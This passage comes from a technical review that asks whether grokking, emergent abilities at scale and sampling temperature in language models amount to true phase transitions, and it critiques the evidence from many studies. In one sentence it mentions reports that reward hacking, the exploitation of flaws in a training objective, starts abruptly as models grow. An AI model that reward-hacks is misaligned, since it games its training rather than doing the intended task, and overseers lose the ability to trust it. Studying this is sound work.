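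Hong and Hong's main order parameter also depends more on the share of correct words than it appears to. They divide the generated text into windows of 21 words, count the correct words in each and divide the variance of this count by its mean. They expect a ratio of 1 from random, independent events. But if every word is independently correct with probability q, the ratio is 1 − q for correct words and q for incorrect ones. As q rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the first ratio falls from 0.9 to 0.1 and the second rises from 0.1 to 0.9. Gradual improvement in spelling is therefore enough to produce a pattern resembling the "dispersion flip" that Hong and Hong treat as a sign of the transition.

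They also interpret a temporary increase in the variety of misspellings as a sign that the model is crossing a barrier. A simpler explanation is that the model has just begun to write longer words, which can be misspelled in many more ways. There are 26 possible strings of one letter but 17,576 of three letters.

Wang (2026), in *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, varies the size of the network from 81 to 2,001 parameters, but uses this variation to estimate an exponent. The task is XOR, in which the output is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The same four examples serve for both training and evaluation, so the experiment cannot show delayed generalisation. Wang calls the change an abrupt learning transition and cites a companion study of modular addition for the usual kind of grokking.

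Wang's method places the parameters on an artificial graph and treats the gradient, the list of changes that training would make to the parameters, as the start of an avalanche. Any parameter whose gradient is in the top tenth passes 30 per cent of its gradient to its neighbours, which may push them over the threshold too. The size of the largest avalanche grows as N^D, where N is the number of parameters. The exponent D was 0.90 before the network learned the task and 1.20 afterwards. This means the largest avalanche in the largest network was about 18 times the size of that in the smallest network before learning, and about 47 times afterwards.

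Wang regards D = 1, the approximate value for random gradients, as the boundary between two phases. But a value near 1 is expected because, by definition, a tenth of the parameters exceed the threshold at the start. The change in D is evidence that gradients become more strongly related as the network learns. However, D rises continuously during training, and the analysis does not show that it rises more sharply in larger networks. Wang reports no Binder crossing and no comparison with a smooth crossover, so the change in D could accompany either a phase transition or a smooth crossover.

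## Does a language model undergo a phase transition at a critical scale?

The most widely discussed claims about phase transitions in AI compare large language models of different sizes. Some abilities seemed to be missing from every model below a certain scale and present in larger ones. In 2022, researchers described this as a phase transition, citing a 1987 paper about search programs and other computations with many interacting parts.

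### From search trees to language models

In the 1987 paper, Bernardo Huberman and Tad Hogg imagined a computation in which each process sets off further processes. Luu (2017), in *Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence*, explains their model. If every process sets off z others on average, the average total is

1 + z + z² + … = 1/(1 − z)

for z below 1. The total is 10 at z = 0.9, 100 at z = 0.99 and infinite from z = 1 upwards, so z is a control parameter with a critical value of 1.

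If the computation stops after d generations, the total stays finite and the change is smooth, but it becomes sharper as d grows. With 10 generations, raising z from 0.9 to 1.1 increases the total from 6.5 to 16. With 100 generations, it increases the total from 10 to about 138,000.

The same calculation applies to a program that searches a tree and uses a rule of thumb to reject wrong branches. Suppose there are ten branches at each point. If the rule rejects 91 per cent of the wrong ones, z is 0.9 and the program examines about 5 possibilities for each step towards its goal. If the rule rejects only 90.1 per cent, z is 0.99 and the program examines 46. Hogg and colleagues also simulated networks of 100 nodes that pass activity to one another. Activity became widespread once there were enough links, but the change was smoothed out, as expected in a small system.

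Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) applied the term "phase transition" to language models in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, citing Huberman and Hogg. They call an ability emergent if it "is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". Performance stays near chance until models reach a threshold scale, then rises well above chance. They write that this is "also known as a phase transition", a dramatic change that nobody would have foreseen by examining smaller systems.

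This definition keeps the element of surprise in Huberman and Hogg's model, but it does not mention a singularity and it replaces both z and d with a single quantity, scale. Wei and colleagues adapted their broader definition of emergence from Steinhardt (2022), *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*. Steinhardt is more careful with the term "phase transition", using it only for sharp changes and using "emergence" for any qualitative change that comes from an increase in scale.

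The original thresholds are now of historical interest. OpenAI's GPT-3 models first did better than chance at three-digit addition and subtraction at 13 billion parameters. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, the threshold was between 70 billion and 280 billion parameters, depending on the model family. On Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, it was 540 billion. GPT-3's developers had suspected that it failed this test because of its architecture or training objective, but Google's PaLM, a larger model of the same general type, succeeded without the changes they had suggested.

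A threshold of this kind can vary between models. Chinchilla passed the MMLU threshold with a quarter of Gopher's parameters and a similar amount of training computation. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) points out that LLaMA, with 13 billion parameters, later outperformed the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion, on MMLU because it had more training data and better filtering.

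### How a scoring rule can produce a jump

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argue that many reported jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability p¹⁰. This is 0.1 per cent when p is 50 per cent, 35 per cent when p is 90 per cent and 90 per cent when p is 99 per cent.

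In their model, the loss per token, L, falls smoothly as the number of parameters grows. The probability of a correct token is e^(−L), so the probability of k correct tokens is e^(−kL). The table assumes, for illustration, that L halves with every tenfold increase in parameters.

| Parameters | Chance that a token is correct | Wrong tokens out of ten, on average | Chance that all ten are correct |
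|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 50% | 5.0 | 0.1% |
| 10 billion | 71% | 2.9 | 3% |
| 100 billion | 84% | 1.6 | 18% |
| 1 trillion | 92% | 0.8 | 42% |

Longer answers move this curve to the right on a logarithmic scale without changing its shape. In the example, a model needs ten times as many parameters to reach the same accuracy on an answer of 20 tokens. If answer length acted like the size of a system near a phase transition, the curve would also get steeper. Because it doesn't, a jump of this kind is a smooth crossover at any answer length.

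GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition, which Krakauer and colleagues cite, fit the explanation fairly well. The models with 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters scored 1, 8 and 80 per cent. If a correct answer requires getting three digits right independently, the accuracy per digit is the cube root of these scores, or about 22, 43 and 93 per cent. Accuracy per digit rises fairly steadily on a logarithmic scale of model size, although three points are too few to rule out a jump between 13 and 175 billion parameters.

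Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-3's answers to two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong tokens instead of requiring an exact match, the same answers showed smooth improvement with scale. Small test sets had added to the impression of a jump, because a model with an accuracy of 0.1 per cent has about a 90 per cent chance of scoring zero on 100 questions. With more questions, every model scored above chance.

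Schaeffer and colleagues also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Of its 39 preferred metrics, at most 5 showed signs of emergence. For LaMDA, a family of Google models, the jumps in multiple-choice accuracy disappeared under the Brier score, which is the squared error of the model's probabilities. Finally, they deliberately produced apparent emergence in networks that compress and reconstruct images. The reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but the share of images with an error below a chosen cut-off rose abruptly. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the reported emergent abilities may be products of the analysis, but they do not rule out that language models can have such abilities.

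### Jumps that survive a change of metric

One reply is that a smooth metric can be a poor measure of progress. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives the example 4237 + 5487 = 9724. The answer 2724 has only one wrong token but is off by 7,000. The survey also questions the score that Schaeffer and colleagues used to detect emergence in BIG-Bench, which divides the total improvement by the median step from one model to the next. If four models score 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent, the result is 85/10 = 8.5, which is too low to count as emergence despite the large final step. These are fair objections to particular metrics, but they do not show that the probabilities inside the models jump.

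Wei and colleagues found that on six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss improved in small models while accuracy stayed near chance. They thought the lack of partial credit did not fully explain the jumps in accuracy, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, which do not require a long exact answer.

The evidence from Du and colleagues is stronger. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens, and tested them on 12 sets of questions at many points during training. They then plotted performance against training loss instead of scale. On eight of the sets, performance improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, which contain exam questions and mathematical word problems in English and Chinese, it stayed near chance until the loss reached about 2.2 and then climbed gradually. At this loss, the correct token typically has a probability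 of e^(−2.2), or 11 per cent.

On the exam questions, the probability of the correct option also began to rise at this threshold. The Brier score began to improve earlier, but the models were not necessarily learning the answers. On a question with four options, a model that picks one at random with full confidence averages a Brier score of 1.5. A model that gives each option a probability of 25 per cent scores 0.75, which is better, although it is no more likely to be right. A gradual loss of overconfidence could therefore also explain part of the smooth improvement in LaMDA.

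Models of different sizes performed about equally well at the same loss. When loss is the control parameter, the number of parameters can serve as the system size, which it cannot do on an ordinary scaling curve. A phase transition at a loss of 2.2 that sharpened with the number of parameters should produce a sharper bend for the 32-billion-parameter model than for the 1.5-billion-parameter one. But their results fell on the same curve, at least at the resolution of checkpoints about 43 billion tokens apart.

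However, the loss is an awkward control parameter because it results from training and is not set directly by the experimenter. It resembles energy more than temperature, and an average can vary smoothly with energy even at a discontinuous transition. The value of 2.2 also depends on the training text and how it is divided into tokens. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) likewise reports that models with the same loss have similar abilities if their training data has the same composition. But it also reports that the relation between loss and ability is not always predictable, and that a lower loss does not always bring a better score.

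### Different seeds, different thresholds

Most scaling curves show a single training run at each model size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of models at each size and found that the size at which performance jumps depends partly on chance.

In the main experiment, small transformers learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add numbers of 40 digits. The training examples included hints about the position of each digit, and the networks wrote the answer backwards, both of which make it easier to generalise to longer sums. Each network size had 200 seeds, and at many sizes the results split into a low-accuracy group and a high-accuracy group.

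The share of successful runs mostly rose gradually as the networks became wider or deeper, but the most common score jumped. Suppose that failed runs score 0 and successful runs score 90 per cent. If the share of successful runs rises from 40 to 60 per cent, the average score rises from 36 to 54 per cent, but the most common score changes from 0 to 90 per cent. A researcher who does one run at each size is likely to see a jump, and the size at which it appears depends on which runs happened to succeed. In a similar experiment on counting, one random seed gave an abrupt scaling curve and another gave an almost straight one.

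The experiments also revealed an actual threshold, at a smaller size than the jump in the most common result. Highly successful runs on the addition task first appeared at three layers, or at two attention heads per layer, and formed a separate group as soon as they appeared. On the counting task, networks with a single layer never generalised to longer sequences, however wide they were. Zhao and colleagues interpret this failure as a sign that the task requires a minimum capacity. Such a step between whole numbers of layers shows what small architectures can learn, but there is no way to test whether it would sharpen.

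Zhao and colleagues still found the two groups when they measured the largest loss on any single token of the answer. This loss changes continuously with the network's probabilities, so the groups are not just an effect of scoring.

They then turned to Qwen2.5, a family of language models from Alibaba. Training large models from scratch 80 times would have cost too much, so they replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random weights and continued training on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. Each combination of model and mixture in the main comparison had 80 random restarts:

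- With 5 per cent MMLU questions, most of the 0.5-billion-parameter models scored close to zero because they did not give a valid answer.
- With 10 per cent, one group stayed near zero and another scored at least 25 per cent, which is the level of guessing.
- With more than 20 per cent, all the models scored around or above the level of guessing.

The 1.5-billion-parameter model had only the higher group at 10 per cent. The sudden change in these experiments was therefore mainly in the ability to answer in the right format. The restarts also shared most of their weights, so they are weaker evidence about large models trained from scratch.

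A third experiment tested grammar. To turn "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into a question, a model has to move "does", although "doesn't" comes first. Networks with three layers clustered around 70 per cent accuracy. With six layers, most random seeds produced networks that followed the grammatical rule almost every time, but some produced networks that always moved the first verb. Average accuracy changed more abruptly when the training sentences were varied instead of the network's size. It jumped from near zero to about 80 per cent when the share of sentences that favour the grammatical rule reached 10 per cent.

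Some runs that seem to have failed may only need more training. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed ten training runs with different random seeds at each of five sizes of Pythia, a public family of language models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The ability to continue a repeated sequence appeared at very different times in different runs, and earlier on average in larger models. All ten runs acquired it at 160 and 410 million parameters, but some of the smaller models still lacked it at the end of training. If every run stops at the same step, random variation in when the ability appears is enough to produce one group of runs that has it and another that lacks it. The addition networks of Zhao and colleagues had finished learning their training examples, but grokking shows that a network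 can begin to generalise long after that.

In the Pythia models, the ability arrived together with new attention patterns. Baherwani and colleagues imposed the patterns of 16 attention heads from the first checkpoint with the ability on the previous checkpoint, and this recovered most of the improvement. As in Gopalani and Hu's experiments, the attention patterns are a better candidate for an order parameter than the score.

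### How far this resembles coexistence

The results of Zhao and colleagues have the same form as coexistence at a discontinuous transition, because in both cases a smooth average hides two distinct states.

The similarity does not extend to what determines the shares. In a system at equilibrium, the odds between two states depend on the difference in their total free energy, which grows with size. If the free energies differ by 0.001 per part at T = 1, the odds are about 2.7 to 1 for 1,000 parts and 22,000 to 1 for 10,000. The larger the system, then, the narrower the range of conditions in which both states can have a substantial share. Zhao and colleagues found both groups across a wide range of network sizes, but they could not check whether the range narrows as the system grows, because size was the condition they varied.

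Each network also ended in one group and did not switch back and forth the way a small magnet does near a discontinuous transition. The share of networks in each group shows how often training reaches that solution from random starting weights, and need not reflect which solution has the lower free energy. The networks are more like a material made of separate grains, each with its own switching temperature. In explosive percolation, runs with different thresholds can form two groups even when the transition is continuous. The two groups of seeds are good evidence that training can reach two distinct solutions, but they do not establish that there is a phase transition or what its order would be.

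### When scale is both the control parameter and the size

If only the size of the earlier two-state magnet changes, in a weak field with h/T fixed at 0.001, the magnetisation reaches 10 per cent of its maximum at about 100 spins and 90 per cent at about 1,470. On a logarithmic scale of size, this looks much like an emergent ability, with almost no magnetisation at small sizes and then a rise to near the maximum over a 15-fold range. However, there is no singularity at 1,000 spins or at any other finite number. Halving the field doubles the size at which the rise occurs but does not make the rise sharper.

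The critical scale of a language model could be a similar crossover. The usual curves don't include a second quantity that could show whether the change sharpens. The same problem affects reports that reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in a training objective, begins abruptly as models grow.

Every point on a scaling curve is a separately trained network, which complicates the comparison with a phase transition. A larger block of iron contains the same kind of atoms under the same conditions, but a larger language model has a new set of weights and usually more training computation. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that no single number captures scale and suggest treating emergence as a function of many correlated variables. Krakauer and colleagues add that the parts of a magnet are alike and follow simple rules, whereas training adjusts each weight individually to fit a complex body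 of data. In their view, a sudden rise in a score counts as emergence only if the network has also reorganised internally in a way that allows a simpler description of what it does.

Some papers still use model size itself as the control parameter. In *Phase Transitions in Large Language Models and the O(N) Model*, Sun and Haghighat (2025) compared six Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They had the models generate nonsense and calculated an energy from the similarity between token vectors. The energy behaved differently in the three smaller models than in the three larger ones, and they placed the critical size at about 7 billion parameters. But they tested no models between 3 and 7 billion parameters, and without a second size variable they couldn't distinguish a transition from a gradual change.

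*Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) has even less evidence. It estimates a threshold of about 50 billion parameters from its own results for models with 8 to 13 billion parameters and one published result for a 70-billion-parameter model, and calls the estimate "highly speculative".

*Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (2025) proposes a thermodynamic transition in which reasoning ability jumps once a growing model can store enough knowledge. It bases this on the Gardner capacity, the largest number of examples per weight that a network can store. This capacity is a ratio, like the control parameter in Györgyi's perceptron, which suggests that the control parameter for a language model could be its scale divided by some measure of task size, rather than scale alone. Researchers could then test whether the change at a fixed ratio becomes sharper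 as the model and task grow together.

### Percolation over concepts

Percolation has a suitable control parameter, the ratio of links to nodes, but not every use of percolation keeps the control parameter separate from the system's size. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) treats emergence with scale as percolation on a graph whose nodes are partial models of a problem. It supposes that a larger network can form more of these partial models, and that an ability appears when a path opens to a good solution. Adding parameters therefore adds nodes, so the number of parameters still acts as both the control parameter and the size.

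Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (*A Percolation Model of Emergence*, 2024) use the amount of data as the control parameter instead. They trained a small transformer on sentences from an artificial language with 900 entities, such as "man" or "telephone", and 18,000 properties, such as "tall". The entities and properties belong to ten classes, and a sentence is valid only if it combines an entity with a property from the same class. The training sentences contain only some of the valid pairs.

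The network learned the grammar within about 100 steps and the rules for combining subjects, verbs and objects at around 1,000. At roughly 10,000 steps, it began to improve at matching entities with descriptions. Its accuracy eventually reached 30 to 35 per cent. Memorising the training pairs would have allowed at most 20 per cent, so the network had begun to infer pairs that were not in the training data.

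The percolation model explains how this could happen. Entities and properties are nodes, and each pair that appears in the training data links two of them. Suppose the data contain a man who walks, a man who is stoic and a lawyer who walks. A path then runs from "lawyer" through "walks" and "man" to "stoic", which suggests that a lawyer can be stoic too. With few links, there are only small clusters and few such inferences are possible. A large cluster appears when the number of links reaches about

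√(number of entities × number of properties),

which is roughly 4,000 here, and the transition is continuous. The share of pairs in the data is the control parameter, and the numbers of entities and properties set the size, so the two roles are separate.

The model also predicts that with four times as many properties, the network should need twice as much data to reach the threshold. When Lubana and colleagues varied the number of properties, the transition points for matching descriptions lined up once they divided the training steps by the square root of that number. The threshold for another task, putting scrambled sentences about descriptions back in order, instead grew as the number of properties to the power 1.5, so four times as many properties required eight times as much data. When they doubled the number of entities, this exponent changed to nearly 2, for which they have no explanation.

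This is better support than a single steep curve, because the theory predicts how the threshold moves when the task grows. It does not predict how many training steps are needed to reach the threshold. Percolation should also become sharper in a larger graph, but the comparison with the trained networks concerns the threshold's position, and Lubana and colleagues emphasise that the curves kept similar shapes. Every training step used new sentences, so the amount of data increased with training time, and the change could partly reflect how fast the network learns, as in other sudden changes during training. Training separate networks to completion on different fixed sets of pairs would help to separate the effect of the amount of data from that of training time.

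*An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) applies percolation to model size while keeping the two roles apart. Its nodes are skills, and a link means that the model can combine two of them. A larger model has more links, while the number of skills is the size of the graph. If each skill has c links on average, the share γ of skills in the largest cluster solves

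γ = 1 − e^(−cγ),

which has a solution above zero only when c is greater than 1. At c = 1.5, 2 and 3, the share is 58, 80 and 94 per cent. A task that needs five skills succeeds only if all five are connected, so its success rate is about γ⁵, or 7, 32 and 74 per cent. The transition is still continuous, but the score rises later and looks more like a sudden breakthrough. To test this theory, researchers would have to identify such skills in a trained model and measure the links between them independently of the score that they want to explain.

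### Forecasting the threshold

If there were a known critical point, researchers could estimate it from small models before training a large one. Current methods are more empirical, and *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes several. Some fit test accuracy directly as a power law in training computation, which often works under controlled conditions. Others first predict the loss from the computation and then the test score from the loss. The second step is difficult for tasks like those in the study by Du and colleagues, because all models with a loss above the threshold score near chance, so their scores can't be used to predict where the rise will begin.

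*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes reliably predicting test scores as a continuing challenge, partly because some scores get worse with scale and others fall before rising. Random variation between seeds can produce such a curve. In Zhao and colleagues' counting experiment, average accuracy fell over part of the range as the networks became wider, but only because fewer runs succeeded, while the successful runs kept improving.

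A forecast would therefore have to include both the probability of success and the performance of a successful run. Measuring a small probability takes many runs. If a small model has a 1 per cent chance of acquiring an ability, a researcher needs about 300 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Training a small model directly on the task may take less compute. Zhao and colleagues cite work by Charlie Snell and colleagues in which such training made some abilities appear at a smaller scale, which suggests that the smaller models had enough capacity but too few relevant examples.

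The most precise forecasts so far predict when in training an ability will appear, not at what scale. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their seeds. The ability to continue repeated sequences appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. Induction heads rely on an attention head that attends to the preceding token, and this head formed a median of 975 steps before the ability appeared. The 30 networks formed this head in almost exactly the same order as they acquired the ability. Training loss predicted the order equally well, but only 50 steps in advance.

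Across 80 runs with various settings, the ability typically appeared at about 1.19 times the step at which the warning signal appeared. Howe used this ratio to fix a forecast range before training five networks at a new learning rate, and all five results fell within it. However, the signal can give false alarms. In an artificial language where attending to the preceding token is useful in itself, the head formed in all ten runs that could not develop the full ability. Combining the signal with an early improvement in behaviour removed these false alarms.

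Howe's method requires a known precursor and repeated training runs to calibrate the forecast. Most abilities have no known precursor, and developers usually train their largest models only once. To extend the method to changes that occur with scale, researchers would need to find an internal quantity that changes in small models before their test scores do. *From Approximation to Emergence* lists this as an open problem, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

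## Does sampling temperature take a language model through a critical point?

Unlike scale, sampling temperature can be varied independently of the size of the system. An experimenter can vary the temperature of a single trained network continuously and generate longer texts to see whether any change becomes sharper. Several groups have done this and report something like a phase transition, though at different temperatures. They have good evidence that the text changes markedly, but weaker evidence for a true critical point.

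### How temperature changes the text

Sampling at temperature T gives a token with score z a probability proportional to e^(z/T). Suppose three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1 they have the probabilities the network learned, 67, 24 and 9 per cent. At T = 0.5 these become about 87, 12 and 2 per cent.

These differences compound because each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next. If the top token always continues a repeated phrase, the chance of picking it ten times in a row is 1.7 per cent at T = 1 and 24 per cent at T = 0.5. At T = 0 the program always picks the top token, so it cannot leave the loop. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) found more endless loops at T = 0 than at higher temperatures, especially with long inputs.

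Although each token follows a Boltzmann distribution, the whole text does not. Suppose a text begins with A (60 per cent) or B (40 per cent), and ten equally likely tokens can follow A but only one can follow B. The most probable text is the one that begins with B, at 40 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for each of the others. A magnet cooled to zero temperature would settle in its most probable state, but a language model sampled at T = 0 starts with A and so produces one of the 6 per cent texts. If the energy of a text is minus the logarithm of its probability at T = 1, the average energy in this example rises from 2.05 to 2.81 as the temperature falls from 1 to 0. The average energy of a magnet at equilibrium cannot rise as the magnet cools.

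### Order, disorder and a power law near T = 1

The most detailed evidence for a critical point comes from Nakaishi, Nishikawa and Hukushima's *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages* (2026). They mainly used the 160-million-parameter version of Pythia and generated 10,000 texts for each temperature and length. They replaced every word with its part of speech, which gave sequences of up to 1,024 tags, each one of 18 types.

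To measure correlations, they generated 160,000 texts and calculated how much a proper noun in one position raises the chance of another one further on:

- At T = 0.4, the correlation levels off at a positive value, because the texts repeat themselves.
- At T = 1, it falls as a power law with an exponent of about 0.2, losing 37 per cent with each tenfold increase in distance.
- At T = 1.6, where the text is incomprehensible, it falls faster, but the data do not show whether the decay is exponential.

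They also tested the effect of text length. If m is the share of proper nouns in a text of N tags, then N·Var(m) corresponds to the susceptibility. Suppose half the texts are stuck in loops with 40 per cent proper nouns and the rest in loops with none. Var(m) is then 0.04 at any length, so N·Var(m) is 20 for 512 tags and 41 for 1,024. If each tag instead has an independent 10 per cent chance of being a proper noun, N·Var(m) is 0.09 at every length. The measured values grew in proportion to N below T ≈ 1 and levelled off above it.

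The same pattern appeared in Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and in models trained on Chinese, French, Japanese, Korean and Spanish. It also appeared when Nakaishi and colleagues recorded only which characters were spaces, so the pattern is unlikely to be an artefact of the tagging. Near T = 1 the mix of tags took longer to settle, as it would if there were critical slowing down.

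### Is it a transition or a very long loop?

Nakaishi and colleagues conclude that natural language itself is critical, partly because the model matches human text best near T = 1. But training fits the model to human text at exactly that temperature, so the match is expected with or without a critical point. The power law at T = 1 is also unsurprising, because the human text that the model is fitted to has long-range structure. *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (2026) found that the information shared by neighbouring stretches of books and scientific documents grows as a power of their length over three orders of magnitude. The contrast between low and high temperatures is therefore stronger evidence for a transition.

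Long-lasting loops could produce this contrast without a transition. Suppose the token that continues a loop has a logit 5 higher than that of the only alternative. The loop then lasts about 150 tokens on average at T = 1 and about 22,000 at T = 0.5. In a text of 1,000 tokens, it looks temporary at T = 1 and permanent at T = 0.5, although its average length varies smoothly with T. N·Var(m) would keep growing until the texts were much longer than the loops.

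A fixed network has no true transition above T = 0, however long its texts, because it reads only a fixed number of recent tokens, its context window. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat et al., 2024) shows that such a model is equivalent to a finite-state Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its current one. Above zero temperature, every token has some chance of appearing, so the chain can get from any state to any other. Standard theory then implies that correlations eventually decay exponentially and that long-run averages vary smoothly with temperature. A true transition would require the context window to grow along with the text.

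This limit may have little practical effect, much as the finite number of molecules in a bucket of water does not visibly blur its freezing point. With 50,000 possible tokens and a window of 2,000, a model has about 10^9,400 states, so exponential decay could begin at distances too long to measure. But researchers would still have to show experimentally that the change keeps sharpening over a wide range of lengths and windows. Nakaishi and colleagues do not report a crossing of Binder curves or a direct comparison with a smooth crossover.

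### Searching without an order parameter

Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, developed a method that does not require choosing an order parameter in advance. For each candidate temperature, they pool texts generated at several temperatures just below it and compare them with texts from just above it. Their main measure is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if no text could have come from both sides. A peak in this measure marks a temperature at which the output changes unusually fast.

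The method also works for other control parameters, such as a number in the prompt or the stage of training. In one test, Arnold and colleagues asked a Mistral model whether various whole numbers were larger than 42, and the measure peaked at 42. In another, the measure peaked between 2020 and 2021 for Pythia models, probably because they encode numbers up to 2020 as one token and 2021 as two. Both are real changes in the output, but neither involves a system that grows towards infinite size, so a peak does not show a phase transition in the strict sense.

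They gave the 70-million-parameter Pythia model one prompt and generated 20,480 ten-token continuations at each temperature. The measure peaked at about T = 0.02 and T = 0.5. They describe the output as frozen below the first peak, sensible between the two and random above the second. The locations of the peaks depended strongly on the prompt.

Arnold and colleagues suggest that the upper peak is better described as a crossover. They found a similar peak in a simple model that picks each word independently, according to its overall frequency. A single choice between two tokens can also produce such a peak. If the tokens' scores differ by 1.2, the average energy changes fastest at T = 0.5. With a difference of 0.05, the fastest change is at about T = 0.02, so a near tie between the top tokens could explain the lower peak.

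### Different measures, different temperatures

Mikhaylovskiy (2025), in *States of LLM-generated Texts and Phase Transitions between them*, generated texts ten times as long as those of Nakaishi and colleagues, beginning with the opening of *Moby-Dick*. Periodic repetition disappeared at around T = 0.8. Mikhaylovskiy treats the abruptness of this change as a sign of a phase transition, but tested no temperatures between 0.7 and 1.0, so a gradual change over that interval would look the same. Between those two temperatures, correlations followed a power law only up to about 2,000 words. A critical point could still lie between the tested temperatures, but this result is a reason to doubt that a power law measured over 1,000 tags would continue indefinitely.

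*Generative Criticality in Large Language Model Temperature Scaling* (Ruan, Li and colleagues, 2026) represents each token by its vector in the model and measures how much these vectors fluctuate between texts. This measure, the susceptibility, peaked near T = 1.4, with an estimated exponent of 0.1. With such a small exponent, the temperature has to get about 1,000 times closer to its critical value for the susceptibility to double, so a true divergence is hard to tell from a finite peak. Ruan and colleagues also report that the measurement converges as texts lengthen from 100 to 300 tokens, whereas at a critical point the peak should keep growing with length. They caution that text generation is not an equilibrium process.

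Johnson, Huo and Li (2026), in *Temperature-driven inversion and nonlinear dynamics in ChatGPT-like AIs*, sorted 12,000 continuations from 11 models into repetitive and varied. The two groups were equally common at temperatures between 0.425 and 0.562, depending on the model. The entropy of any two-way division is highest when the halves are equal, so the entropy peak they emphasise at these temperatures would appear with or without a transition. More informatively, Johnson and colleagues found a direction in Llama-3.1-70B's internal activity that predicts repetition. Pushing the activity along this direction at a temperature of 1 made the text more repetitive, which supports the idea that feedback maintains repetitive loops.

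| Study | Models | Text length | What changes | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nakaishi and colleagues | Pythia, up to 2.8 billion parameters, and models for five other languages | Up to 1,024 tags | Growth of fluctuations with text length | About 1 |
| Arnold and colleagues | Pythia, 70 million parameters | 10 tokens | Distribution of outputs | About 0.02 and 0.5 |
| Mikhaylovskiy | Qwen2.5-1.5B and Phi-3-Mini | 10,000 tokens | Periodic repetition | About 0.8 |
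| Ruan and colleagues | Qwen3, 0.6 to 32 billion parameters | Mostly 300 tokens | Fluctuations of token vectors | About 1.4 |
| Johnson and colleagues | 11 models, up to 70 billion parameters | Up to 300 tokens | Half of the texts are varied | 0.425 to 0.562 |

Nakaishi and Johnson both tested five of the same Pythia models but arrived at temperatures of about 1 and about 0.5, respectively. Different networks may well have different critical temperatures, but that would not explain this gap. The prompts and lengths differed, and the temperature that gives an equal split need not be the temperature of a singularity. Measuring all these quantities on the same texts, at several lengths, would show whether they converge on one temperature.

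### Power laws without a critical temperature

A power law can also come from hierarchy. In *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages*, Kühn and Rosenow (2026) studied an artificial language in which one symbol produces two, each of those produces two, and so on, giving a text of 1,024 tokens after ten generations. They knew the language's rules, so they could calculate the exact probability of every next token and apply a sampling temperature without training a network.

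The information that one token carries about another followed a power law at every temperature they tested. The exponent changed smoothly with temperature, and they found neither a plateau at low temperature nor exponential decay at high temperature. At the highest temperatures, however, the signal was so weak that the power law was fitted to as few as three levels of the tree.

The shape of the tree explains the power law. Suppose the correlation between two symbols is multiplied by q for each branch on the path between them. Tokens that are r places apart in the text are about 2 log₂ r branches apart, so their correlation is

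q^(2 log₂ r) = r^(−2 log₂(1/q)).

For q = 0.9, the correlation is 0.53 at a distance of 8 tokens and 0.15 at 512. If it fell by 10 per cent with every token instead, it would be about 4 × 10⁻²⁴ at 512. Less noise brings q closer to 1 and flattens the power law, but the power law doesn't require a special value of q.

Kühn and Rosenow do not rule out a critical point in real language models, which can learn more than a fixed tree. Their explanation may not fit human language either. Nakaishi, Yoshida and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Relationship between the Power Law and Hierarchical Structures*, tested it on the grammatical structure of English and Japanese sentences. Correlations did not decay exponentially along the branches, and the trees were too lopsided for distance in the text to grow exponentially with distance in the tree. The explanation could still work for larger units,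 such as paragraphs and chapters, but there is too little annotated data to test this.

### Random language models

Researchers have also studied whether grammars themselves have phase transitions. In 2019, Eric De Giuli proposed the random language model, which gives the rules of a grammar random weights. The model's "temperature" controls how unequal these weights are, so it is a property of the grammar, not of the sampling. At high temperature the rules are almost equally likely and the output is gibberish. As the temperature falls, a few rules come to dominate and the text becomes structured.

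Nakaishi and Hukushima (2021), in *Absence of Phase Transition in Random Language Model*, argued that this change is a smooth crossover if the grammar has a finite number of symbols, even for infinitely long texts. How often each symbol appears depends on a finite table of probabilities that vary smoothly with temperature.

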